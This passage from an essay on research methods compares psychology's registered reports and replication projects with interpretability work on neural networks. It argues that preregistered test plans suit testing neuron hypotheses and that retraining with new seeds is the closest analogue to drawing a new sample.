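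Some psychology journals also introduced registered reports, for which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Many registered reports repeated studies that people already doubted, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap suggests that ordinary journals had been leaving out many negative results.

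Registered reports might help interpretability more than reruns would. Preregistered pass marks stop researchers from reinterpreting a result afterwards, but they don't improve a weak test. A reviewer who sees the plan for neuron 417 can ask for boats on trailers to be included before the test is run. A reviewer of Ioffe and Szegedy's plan could have asked how they would measure internal covariate shift. The format suits conjectures that are ready to test, but would be a poor fit for the early exploration that produces most conjectures.

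Psychology's large replication projects exposed chance findings well because each repeat drew a new sample of people. Repeating a measurement on a trained network exposes much less, because the network gives the same activations every time for the same input. Chance affects the results earlier, through the examples a researcher picks and the seed that sets the starting weights, so the closest equivalent to a new sample of people is a new training run, as in Paulo and Belrose's comparison of sparse autoencoders.
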